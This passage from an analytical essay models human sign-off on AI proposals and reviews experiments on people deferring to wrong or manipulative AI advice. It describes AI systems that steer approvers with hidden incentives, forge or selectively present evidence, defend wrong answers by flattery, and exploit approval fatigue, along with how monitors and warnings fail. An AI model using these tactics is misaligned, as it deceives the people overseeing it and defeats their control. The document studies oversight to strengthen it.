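*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*).

If *E* and *e* are the same in both cases, the difference is

*eE*(1 − *α*)*B*.

This product is the model's version of residual protection, so there is none if any factor is zero. That happens if the AI has learned nothing, because it then has no preferred option to push, or if the director has learned nothing and so can't tell when to object. According to Aghion and Tirole, authority over a decision matters only when both parties are informed about the consequences.

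In an example with illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, the best bid is worth 100 (in thousands of euros). The director has a 0.2 chance of finding it, the AI has a 0.9 chance of being informed, and *α* is 0.3. If the director has authority, she gets 20 from her own knowledge and 21.6 from signing what the AI recommends, a total of 41.6 before the cost of her effort. If the AI decides, she gets 27 from its favourite bid and 2 from the cases where it found nothing, a total of 29. Keeping authority is therefore worth 12.6 before the cost of her effort, although she finds the best bid only one time in five. If she never checks anything, *E* is 0 and she gets 27 either way.

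The director also chooses how hard to check, and she checks less when she trusts the AI more, even if that trust is mistaken. When she holds the authority, the reward for raising *E* is (1 − *αe*)*B*, which falls as the AI becomes better informed and as its wishes come closer to hers. With the numbers above, the reward is 73. If the AI's good record convinces her that *α* is 0.9, it drops to 19. Suppose the effort of checking reduces her payoff by 182.5 × *E*², which makes 0.2 her best choice of *E* at a reward of 73. At 19, she would cut *E* to about 0.05. That is sensible if she is right about the AI. But if *α* is really still 0.3, her change of opinion alone has reduced the value of her authority from 12.6 to 3.3.

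### Overload and urgency

A superior with many subordinates has to divide her attention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the burden of checking depends on the total amount she does, so each extra subordinate makes it harder to check the others.

If the director has five AI systems like the first, each handling a different purchase, she reduces *E* from 0.2 to 0.04 on each purchase under the same cost formula. Her authority is then worth about 2.5 per purchase and 12.6 in total, which is exactly what it was worth with one system. She signs four more decisions than before, but the hospital gains no protection. The real authority over most of the decisions has moved to the AI systems without any change in the rules.

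Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always accept some overload, because a boss who is too busy to interfere gives her staff a reason to show initiative. That benefit matters much less for software, which isn't discouraged when someone overrules it.

Overload can also make deference rational for an approver who knows better than the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this with a reward for a correct decision, a penalty for a wrong one, and the effort of working out the answer. A person who wants the best result for herself accepts the AI's advice unless her own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of thinking takes away 2. The margin is 2/20, or 10 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85 per cent of the time defers to an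 AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the reward and penalty are both 100, the margin shrinks to 1 percentage point and she does her own work. The margin depends on her own stake, which may be tiny compared with the harm that a wrong approval does to others.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends countering rubber-stamping under a heavy workload by getting the approver's own judgement before showing the recommendation, limiting the workload, and auditing a sample of agreements. It also suggests that approvers write down a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. In the model's terms, the first two measures raise *E*, and auditing and written reasons reduce the advantage of signing without looking.

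Urgency works through a different trade-off. The superior can start checking only after the subordinate makes a proposal, and the proposal is useful for a limited time. While she checks, she forgoes any benefit from the proposal. If she finds something better, she benefits from it only for the time left.

Suppose a flu outbreak fills the hospital, and the AI proposes a plan for moving nurses between wards. The director has roughly a 20 per cent chance per day of finding the best plan, *α* is again 0.3, and a day's benefit counts the same whenever it comes. With each further day of checking, she loses 0.3 of a day's full benefit and has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 0.7 for each day that remains. Checking is worthwhile only while more than about two days are left. If the outbreak will last ten days, she should check for nearly eight before giving up and signing, but she should sign at once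 if it will last only two.

A deadline can make the right of refusal ineffective even when the approver is diligent and the AI does not lie. It also gives a subordinate a reason to bring a proposal late. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it, and add that a late proposal could make the superior suspicious enough to look more closely. With an AI, that defence depends on the approver knowing that the AI could have made the proposal sooner.

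### What an uninformed approver can still do

The formula gives no protection when *E* is zero. This is too pessimistic, because the basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite is always worth something to the superior. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) build on Aghion and Tirole and explicitly make a similar assumption, that both parties would approve an idea if they learned nothing more about it. Blind approval is reasonable under that assumption, but much less so if some proposals are disastrous.

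Aghion and Tirole deal with this in a footnote. They add an option that would lose the superior money, and she doesn't know which one it is. If the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once she sees it, she can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate shows her that it is not the bad one. The director could insist on a security certificate and phone the laboratory that issued it. She still wouldn't know whether the AI had chosen the best bid, but she would have ruled out the one that leaks patients' records. This fails if the AI can forge the certificate and controls the phone line.

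If no proof is available, she can still refuse. The arithmetic here extends the model and does not appear in Aghion and Tirole's paper. Suppose a normal proposal gains her 30 and a disastrous one loses her 1,000. If *p* is the probability of disaster, signing is worth

30(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*,

which is negative once *p* exceeds 30/1,030, or about 2.9 per cent. At 5 per cent, signing 100 proposals unread would lose her 2,150 on average, and refusing all of them loses nothing. An AI that could act without her would cause that loss of 2,150, so her authority protects the hospital although she knows nothing about any particular bid.

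Refusing everything also means losing 95 good proposals, so she will want a better policy. Suppose an easy test catches nine disasters out of ten and never rejects a good proposal. If she signs whatever passes, she gains 2,850 from the good proposals and loses 500 from the disasters that slip through, for a net gain of 2,350. The test doesn't help her identify the best bid, so it would count for little in the original formula, but it provides nearly all the protection she needs for a decision with one terrible outcome.

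She needs a fairly good estimate of *p*. If she believes it is 1 per cent, she will sign all 100 proposals, expecting to gain 1,970. An AI with a long record of sound advice can lead an approver to underestimate *p* in this way, particularly if disasters are too rare to have shown up in the record yet.

Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. The director could do this deliberately, signing routine purchases quickly and saving her attention for those that could cost a million. But those purchases are hard to recognise if the AI describes each purchase to her.

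### The prosecutor and the judge

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, people know either everything or nothing. A clever adviser would often prefer the decider to have partial information. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow study how much such an adviser can influence a decider who is perfectly rational and fully aware of what the adviser wants.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. In the model, she also convicts when the two are equally likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing, for example, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor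 must report the outcome honestly.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an imperfect investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50 per cent, so she convicts.

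| Per 100 defendants | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor decides alone | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Judge, no investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Judge, prosecutor's best investigation | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge, perfect investigation | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent, but the judge is right 70 per cent of the time either way. He has steered her without making her worse off on average by her own standard, and he can't make her worse off than that. As *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains, extra information cannot hurt a rational decider, because she can always ignore it. The paper shows that the same holds for one type of decider who weighs evidence incorrectly.

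The first row of the table, which is not part of Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, shows what would happen if the judge had no final say. A prosecutor who could convict people himself would convict all 70 innocent defendants. The judge lets 30 of them be convicted, so *q*, the share of harmful proposals that she accepts, is about 0.43. The prosecutor chooses all the evidence she sees, so her protection comes from knowing how common guilt is and what his investigation can and cannot show.

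The result is still uncomfortable because 30 innocent people go to prison, whereas previously 30 guilty people would have gone free. The judge's score weights these errors equally, although most legal systems do not. If she convicted only when she was at least 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate just over three innocent people instead of 30, and *q* would fall below 0.05. An approver can therefore limit how far an adviser steers her by requiring more certainty before she approves, even if she cannot investigate anything herself.

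In a footnote, Kamenica and Gentzkow consider the extreme case, in which the judge can bind herself in advance to acquit whenever there is any doubt. The prosecutor can then win a conviction only by proving guilt beyond doubt. His best response is a perfect investigation, which proves the guilt of all 30 guilty defendants and makes all 100 verdicts right. The judge resembles the director who won't sign without proof. Her rule works only if a perfect investigation is possible and she keeps her word even when she is 99 per cent certain that a defendant is guilty.

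The same reasoning applies to the hospital if the AI can design the tests that its proposals have to pass. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposals are disastrous and the AI is trying to get all of them approved. The director signs only if the chance of disaster is at most 2.9 per cent. The AI can choose a test that passes every good proposal and about 57 per cent of the disastrous ones, which brings the risk among those that pass down to her limit. She signs every proposal that passes, and her gains and losses cancel out, leaving her no better off than if she had refused everything but far better off than if the AI had acted alone. If she had initially believed that only 1 per cent were disastrous, the AI would not have needed a test.

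*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this framework to a misaligned AI. A human has to answer several yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of ten devices is safe, and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows the truth and wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are independent, the AI's best strategy gives her no more right answers, on average, than she would get alone. If they are related, a message about one device can reveal something about another, so she may do better. Her gain is at most half the gap between her expected score alone and a perfect score, so someone who would expect seven out of ten alone can expect at most 8.5 with the AI. The best example they found has six questions and improves her score by about 26 per cent.

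These results support both sides a little. A rational approver loses nothing by listening to a misaligned adviser, but she shouldn't expect to learn much.

### What a deceptive adviser changes

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is manipulative but honest. An AI that deceives its approver can violate several of the assumptions that the judge's protection depends on.

The judge can rely on the results the prosecutor reports. Suppose instead that he forges them so that every investigation seems to point to guilt, and that she suspects nothing. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, the same as if he had decided alone. Her authority no longer provides any protection, although her reasoning is as good as before.

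Forgery does this only because the judge trusts him. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser who can bind himself to honest reporting gains at least as much as he would under any other rules of communication with a rational judge. If she knew that he could say anything without penalty, she would ignore him, acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. The danger is that she may be wrong about how honest he is. She might eventually discover her mistake, since an honest investigation would point to guilt in about 60 cases out of 100.

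The judge also knows how he designed the investigation. An approver who reads an AI's summary of 10,000 documents usually doesn't know how the AI produced it. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI support for managers' decisions, points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The director who compares three bids on a shortlist may not know that the AI left out the best bid.

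The judge also knows independently that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. If she had to rely on the prosecutor for that figure, he could tell her it was 60 per cent, and she would convict everyone without any investigation. The prosecutor in the model also cannot change what the judge stands to gain or lose, so the model leaves out bribes and threats.

Finally, the judge faces no opponent who reacts to what she knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a defender does worse against an attacker with an informed AI's help than with no AI. In these games, the attacker knows about the AI, and the AI cannot credibly promise to keep quiet. This matters for military decisions, where a rival may plan around the advice a commander is likely to get.

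Deception can harm the decider by keeping her from acting. *Friend or Foe*, a 2025 paper, models delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown. In the model, an adversarial AI sometimes does best by reporting that useful data contain no information. The decider then sticks to her usual choice and misses a benefit she never hears about. A right to refuse doesn't help her in this case, because the AI hasn't proposed anything.

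Rules can provide some of the judge's safeguards. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that leading medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. The hospital could copy the second rule by fixing its criteria and tests before the AI opens the bids, then having someone else run the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be part of the reason. Experiments are needed to measure how often real approvers fall short of the judge.

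### Authority as a reason to stay informed

The value of the director's authority depends on what she knows, but people also have more reason to find things out when they will have to make the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the reward for checking is (1 − *αe*)*B* when the superior holds the authority and (1 − *e*)*B* when the subordinate does. For the director, these are 73 and 10. If she handed the purchase over to the AI, she would soon know very little about record systems, which would make it harder to take the decision back later.

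Orzach and Quist likewise find that a superior works at least as hard to inform herself when she keeps the decision as when she delegates it. They open with Apple's Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. He kept real as well as formal authority over design because he followed it closely, which was worthwhile because he could act on what he learned.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. Their examples include a lorry driver, who might want to drive too fast but can cope with unusual roadworks that confuse the software. Let *k* be the probability that the AI finds the option that is best for the organisation. Let *b* be what the employee gains from his own favourite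 option, and *s* the share of *b* that he gets from the AI's choice instead. His reward for learning about the options is

(1 − *ks*)*b* if he decides, and (1 − *k*)*b* if the AI decides.

The reward for learning is at least as large with authority as without it, because an employee without authority gains nothing from learning whenever the AI has an answer of its own. With *k* at 0.6, *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 1, the reward is 0.7 with authority and 0.4 without. If the AI improves until *k* is 0.9, these fall to 0.55 and 0.1. Athey and colleagues say an employee without authority is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

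The loss of effort can outweigh the help the AI gives. In one version of the model, an employee's favourite option is worth 90 per cent as much to the organisation as the best one. Without an AI, he puts in full effort and the organisation gets 90 per cent of the best option's value. If the organisation gives the final decision to an AI that finds the best option 30 per cent of the time, he puts in less effort and the figure drops to about 74 per cent. The AI has to succeed nearly 89 per cent of the time before the organisation is better off than without one. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want to keep its AI less reliable than it could be, or even use a biased one whose choices annoy the employee enough to keep him alert. These results depend on how strongly effort responds to incentives, which Athey and colleagues assume rather than measure.

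*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws on this result and treats the effort of human verification as what determines whether AI augments people's work or hollows it out.

The model of Athey and colleagues assumes that the AI serves the organisation and that only the employee may want something else. It therefore supports only part of the case for keeping a human in charge of an AI that might be misaligned. It shows why holding the decision gives someone a reason to learn, but not that the person will catch a deceptive adviser. Within the model, an employee who decides has more reason to learn than one who doesn't, however good the AI becomes. If *k* reaches 1, an employee without authority has no reason to learn anything, while one who decides still has a reward of (1 − *s*)*b* for learning. That reward is zero only if he thinks the AI's choice is always as good for him as his own.

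## Whether people reject bad advice from an AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge cannot lose on average by listening to a manipulative prosecutor, because she knows exactly how much weight his evidence deserves. People rarely know this about an AI's advice. They may also have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A stronger bias moves *q*, the share of harmful proposals that an approver accepts, closer to 1. Several recent experiments have measured something similar to *q* by giving people bad advice and letting them decide whether to follow it.

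### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues used questions with a definite answer, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In the third of their four experiments, 420 American students answered 30 two-option questions and said how confident they were. Each student then got advice on five of the questions from an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

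On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. For the fifth, the researchers picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer. Some also learned the true answer after each question. Everyone could keep their original answer.

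| First four answers | True answers shown | Gave way after talking | Held firm after talking | Gave way after a hint | Held firm after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | No | 48% | 52% | 16% | 84% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 79% | 6% | 94% |
| All right | No | 38% | 62% | 19% | 81% |
| All right | Yes | 67% | 33% | 25% | 75% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the students more likely to reject the assistant's advice. They deferred 48 per cent of the time to an assistant that had always been wrong and 38 per cent of the time to one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback cut the rate for the always-wrong assistant to 21 per cent, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from people changing their minds at random.

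The last row is the most worrying for an approver. These students had seen the assistant be right four times, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer on its advice, though they had been almost certain of it. The assistant resembles Rushing's adviser, who is nearly always useful and lies once. An approver who works with a good AI will also get feedback that mostly confirms its advice, so feedback may not protect her against a rare harmful proposal.

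Four questions in one session are weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI after months of working with it, however. In the fourth experiment, the share of people who deferred to an AI with a perfect record rose only from 83 per cent on the first question to 90 per cent on the last, and that rise could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI tends to start high and drop when people see the AI fail.

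The students had little reason to resist, since nobody paid them for correct answers. On the other hand, the assistant abandoned its position in about 8 per cent of the conversations in this experiment, mostly on the last question, so some of the students who held firm no longer had to resist it.

People resisted far less when they started out unsure. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback throughout, and the last question was one they had answered with only about 21 per cent confidence. When the assistant argued for a falsehood, 96 per cent of the 24 students for whom it had always been right gave way, as did 71 per cent of the 21 for whom it had been right half the time. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the right to refuse does very little to protect someone with no opinion of her own. The director choosing between unfamiliar record systems is probably closer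 to these students than to the confident ones.

The fourth experiment also bears on the comparison with slanted human advisers. Some of its 263 decision-makers, all recruited online, got their advice from another participant instead of an AI. On the last question, people gave way to false claims 63 per cent of the time when the adviser was an AI and 33 per cent when it was a human. But the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and a defence official would surely have been harder to resist.

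### Assistants with hidden aims

The students had a correct answer to defend, but many decisions involve choosing between options with different advantages, which gives an adviser more room to steer. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied such choices with 233 people. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others chose how to deal with a personal problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

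Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options, talked with an AI for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the AI tried to help. Another had a secret points system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and none for the good one.

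| Type of decision | AI's aim | Moved to a harmful option | Stayed with a harmful option | Kept or moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Helpful | 28.3% | 23.3% | 48.4% |
| Purchases | Hidden harmful aim | 61.4% | 23.7% | 14.9% |
| Personal problems | Helpful | 12.8% | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Personal problems | Hidden harmful aim | 42.3% | 20.7% | 36.9% |

The last column is the sum of two of the study's categories. The purchase percentages come from the study's detailed results and differ slightly from those in its abstract.

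With the manipulative AI, people moved to a harmful option in 61 per cent of purchase decisions. In most of the other 39 per cent, they already preferred a harmful option and stuck with it, so only 15 per cent of purchase decisions ended well, compared with 37 per cent of decisions about personal problems. Even when the AI was trying to help, people moved to a harmful option in 28 per cent of purchase decisions, so the manipulation doesn't explain every bad choice. The AI's hidden aim raised the rate of such moves by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for personal problems.

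Sabour and colleagues gave a third version of the AI a list of established psychological tactics, and it steered people about as well as the version without one. An AI that has a reason to steer people may not need special training in manipulation to do so.

The decisions and stakes were imaginary. The products had no names or brands, so people could not rely on familiar ones, but they also could not look the products up. A real buyer could search for reviews of the fitness tracker and might find that no customer had ever received it.

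Few people recognised the manipulation. In the purchase decisions, 87 per cent of those with the manipulative AI called it helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Jones and colleagues found that students knew their assistant was unreliable after feedback had exposed four wrong answers, but considered honest error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them. An approver who rejects a proposal because she thinks the AI made a mistake may simply carry on, but if she suspects deception, she has a reason to check everything else it has told her.

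### When people push back

An approver with doubts will often ask the AI to explain its advice, but the explanation comes from the same source as the advice. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants tried to check the model's output.

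The model first answered questions and objections with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If a consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider range of arguments and tried to build rapport, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch. In one exchange, it apologised for the confusion but blamed the user for not providing any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, not 72. The 72 may be the ones who tried to check the output, but neither account explains the difference.

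Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation and how many rejected it, so we can't estimate *q* from the study. It does show that asking an AI for its reasons is a poor way to test them, because a model may defend a bad answer as energetically as a good one. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, thinks that users are either persuaded or worn down. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give little support to the idea that users are worn down. Longer conversations made no clear difference to persuasion in the third and fourth experiments, and were associated with slightly less persuasion in the second. But those conversations lasted a few minutes, and a consultant may argue with a model for hours.

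Pushing back sometimes worked in the same experiments. When the AI was arguing for a falsehood and the person had initially disagreed, it conceded in 11 per cent of conversations. It conceded more often on some falsehoods. For example, it gave up in more than half of its attempts to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its tenth-day size on day five, when the answer is day nine. This suggests that an approver should ask questions whose answers she can work out herself.

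A user can't count on newer models to concede as often as GPT-4.5 did. GPT-4.5 made all the AI concessions, while GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, made none in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question and some others by then, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood.

### What helps people refuse

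The best evidence from real work dates from 2020, when De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare call workers followed erroneous risk scores less often than correct ones. These workers could override the tool selectively, which people must be able to do for their final say to protect against bad advice. One plausible reason is that call workers also hear the caller's account, so they have some information that doesn't come through the tool.

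However, a risk score can't respond to objections. In the experiment with confident students, without feedback, a one-line hint from an assistant with a bad record persuaded 16 per cent of them, and a conversation persuaded 48 per cent. If this difference carries over to workplaces, the results for risk scores will overstate how well people resist advice from an AI that can answer their objections.

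Conversation made people more willing to accept advice in general, but it also helped them tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, 81 per cent came to agree with it after a conversation when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. With hints, 25 per cent came to agree when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. An approver who must let good proposals through might therefore prefer a conversation, while one who mainly has to stop a rare disaster might be safer with a short written recommendation and her own sources.

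People are better at rejecting bad advice from an AI when they already know the right answer, but their confidence is an unreliable sign that they know it. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI giving bad advice would persuade 82 per cent of people who start out correct and 50 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of those who start out correct and 90 per cent confident. Yet 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. If an organisation told its approvers to trust their confidence, they would therefore reject some good advice too.

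Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability did know more, but they were no better at resisting the AI's bad advice. Enjoying effortful thinking predicted resistance slightly better than expertise did. These results cast doubt on the common hope that a human expert will catch an AI's errors, although a student who rates her own physics as advanced has far less expertise than an engineer who has worked at a substation for twenty years.

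Another common recommendation is to make approvers form a judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on such "cognitive forcing", which makes people pause or commit themselves before going on. In single decisions, it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions of it did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Jones and Sabour both had participants record an opinion before the AI said anything, and many still gave way. A first judgement gives approvers something to compare with the AI's advice, but no new evidence for answering its arguments.

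An AI's explanations can make people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This suggests that an approval form should contain claims the approver can check easily. "The relay tripped at 14:05 on Tuesday" takes a minute to check against a log, while a ten-page analysis of why the relay is probably faulty may take longer to check than a visit to the substation would take.

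Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested warnings. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that flattered them, favoured certain brands or otherwise tried to steer them. In some groups, a second program watched the conversation and warned participants when it detected such behaviour. The results were:

- Without warnings, people followed 71.7 per cent of the AI's steered recommendations and resisted 28.3 per cent.
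- With a warning at the moment of steering, they followed 53.7 per cent and resisted 46.3 per cent.
- With the same warning and a requirement to write a response, they followed 63.0 per cent and resisted 37.0 per cent. This was not clearly different from either of the other groups.

Explaining the tricks in advance had no significant effect. Although some participants resisted the recommendations, 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative message. Apparently, people can resist manipulation without being able to identify it. They may also recognise a problem and still follow the advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had learned that their assistant was wrong four times in a row followed its last recommendation 61 per cent of the time, though that recommendation was right for about half of them. Afterwards, they rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out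 of 7.

More detailed warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 488 people in which some were shown an AI adviser's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the adviser's aim than those of a control group, but the experiment didn't measure whether they rejected the advice. Such warnings also require detecting the manipulation, which could be hard if the adviser is more capable than the program monitoring it, or if it steers people only by choosing which true facts to mention.

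### When approvals multiply

The people in these experiments made three to five decisions, with several minutes for each, but an employee who supervises AI agents may face dozens of requests in a day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Users who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the underlying task, so they become worse at noticing when something is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

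Experienced developers who supervise coding agents already take shortcuts, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues review. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These are sensible ways to save time when the agent is honest and competent, but an agent that wanted to hide something could leave it out of the plan and write code that still passes the tests.

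The paper is an argument based on other people's research. It makes approval fatigue plausible but doesn't show how quickly it sets in or how much it raises *q*. The experiments above offer only hints. Sabour and colleagues found that people seemed to become more susceptible with each personal problem, but there were only three problems and the trend fell just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants got no feedback, reliance on the AI did not change systematically over five questions. Neither experiment lasted long enough to tire participants much.

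When a reviewer gets more requests, a larger share of the harmful ones can get through, even if she stays just as alert, skilled and conscientious. Suppose the engineer at the electricity company has an hour a day for approvals. A careful check takes ten minutes and lets through 20 per cent of harmful requests, while a glance takes almost no time and lets through 90 per cent. With six requests a day, she can check them all carefully, and *q* is 0.2. With 60, she can carefully check only six. If she picks those at random and glances at the rest, *q* rises to 0.83.

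She also sees few bad requests to learn from. If one request in 2,000 is harmful and she reviews 60 a day, she will see one about every 33 working days. Nearly all the feedback she gets will be that the AI was right. Planting flawed requests, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests as a test, could therefore serve as training too. An approver who accepts one learns that the requests can be wrong before a real one causes an accident.

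Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through oversight work, training them to notice their own fatigue, preserving their professional skills, and adding interruptions at important moments. Too many interruptions would lose their effect, because people get used to repeated warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that changing a warning's appearance can slow this down. Requiring approval for only a short list of actions would probably help more, because people would have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

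### Green's criticism and the reply to it

Green argues that people generally can't do what oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. His first claim looks stronger after these experiments, in which people let an AI talk them out of answers they knew, often failed to notice manipulation, and gained little from being told in advance what to look for.

People who reject only some of an AI's bad advice still lower the risk. If the AI had answered the students' last question by itself, it would have been wrong every time. The students stopped between 33 and 79 per cent of those errors after a conversation, depending on the feedback and the assistant's record. Even Sabour's manipulative AI would have done more harm if it could have bought the fitness trackers without asking.

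The reply does not settle Green's main concern, whether the institution should have used the system at all. The students had all answered the last question correctly before they spoke to the assistant, so most would presumably have kept the right answer without it. Their right to refuse limited the harm from a bad assistant but gave the institution no reason to use one.

The experiments also give a rough idea of how far an organisation can relax its other safeguards because a person must approve decisions. If refusals always hold, the other safeguards can let through up to 1/*q* times as much harm, the limit given earlier, before they cancel the benefit of approval. For conversations in the third experiment, the best result was a *q* of 21 per cent, which puts the limit at nearly five times as much harm. The worst was 67 per cent, which puts it at one and a half times as much. If the approver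 is as unsure as the students who gave way 96 per cent of the time, an increase in harm of just over 4 per cent would cancel the benefit of asking her.

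## How strongly AI persuades, and what slowing it down does

An organisation whose approvers reject only some of an AI's bad advice could try slowing the AI down. The electricity company, for example, could limit how much the AI writes or make the engineer wait before she signs. People who think a human's final say still protects against AI influence would expect this to weaken that influence, while people who think the final say becomes a formality would expect the engineer to sign anyway, a little later.

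### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. They first published the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in November.

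In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Half the conversations took 14 minutes or less. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, which showed how much ratings change without persuasion. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

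| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over uncoached debaters is 6.0 points if they are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did.

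The debaters had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. For the second experiment, they also got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

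The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### The throughput test

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of the AI with shorter, slower replies in the second experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

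The delay was easy to impose, because software could simply hold each reply back. The length was harder, since the models followed instructions about it only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target every day:

target = (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

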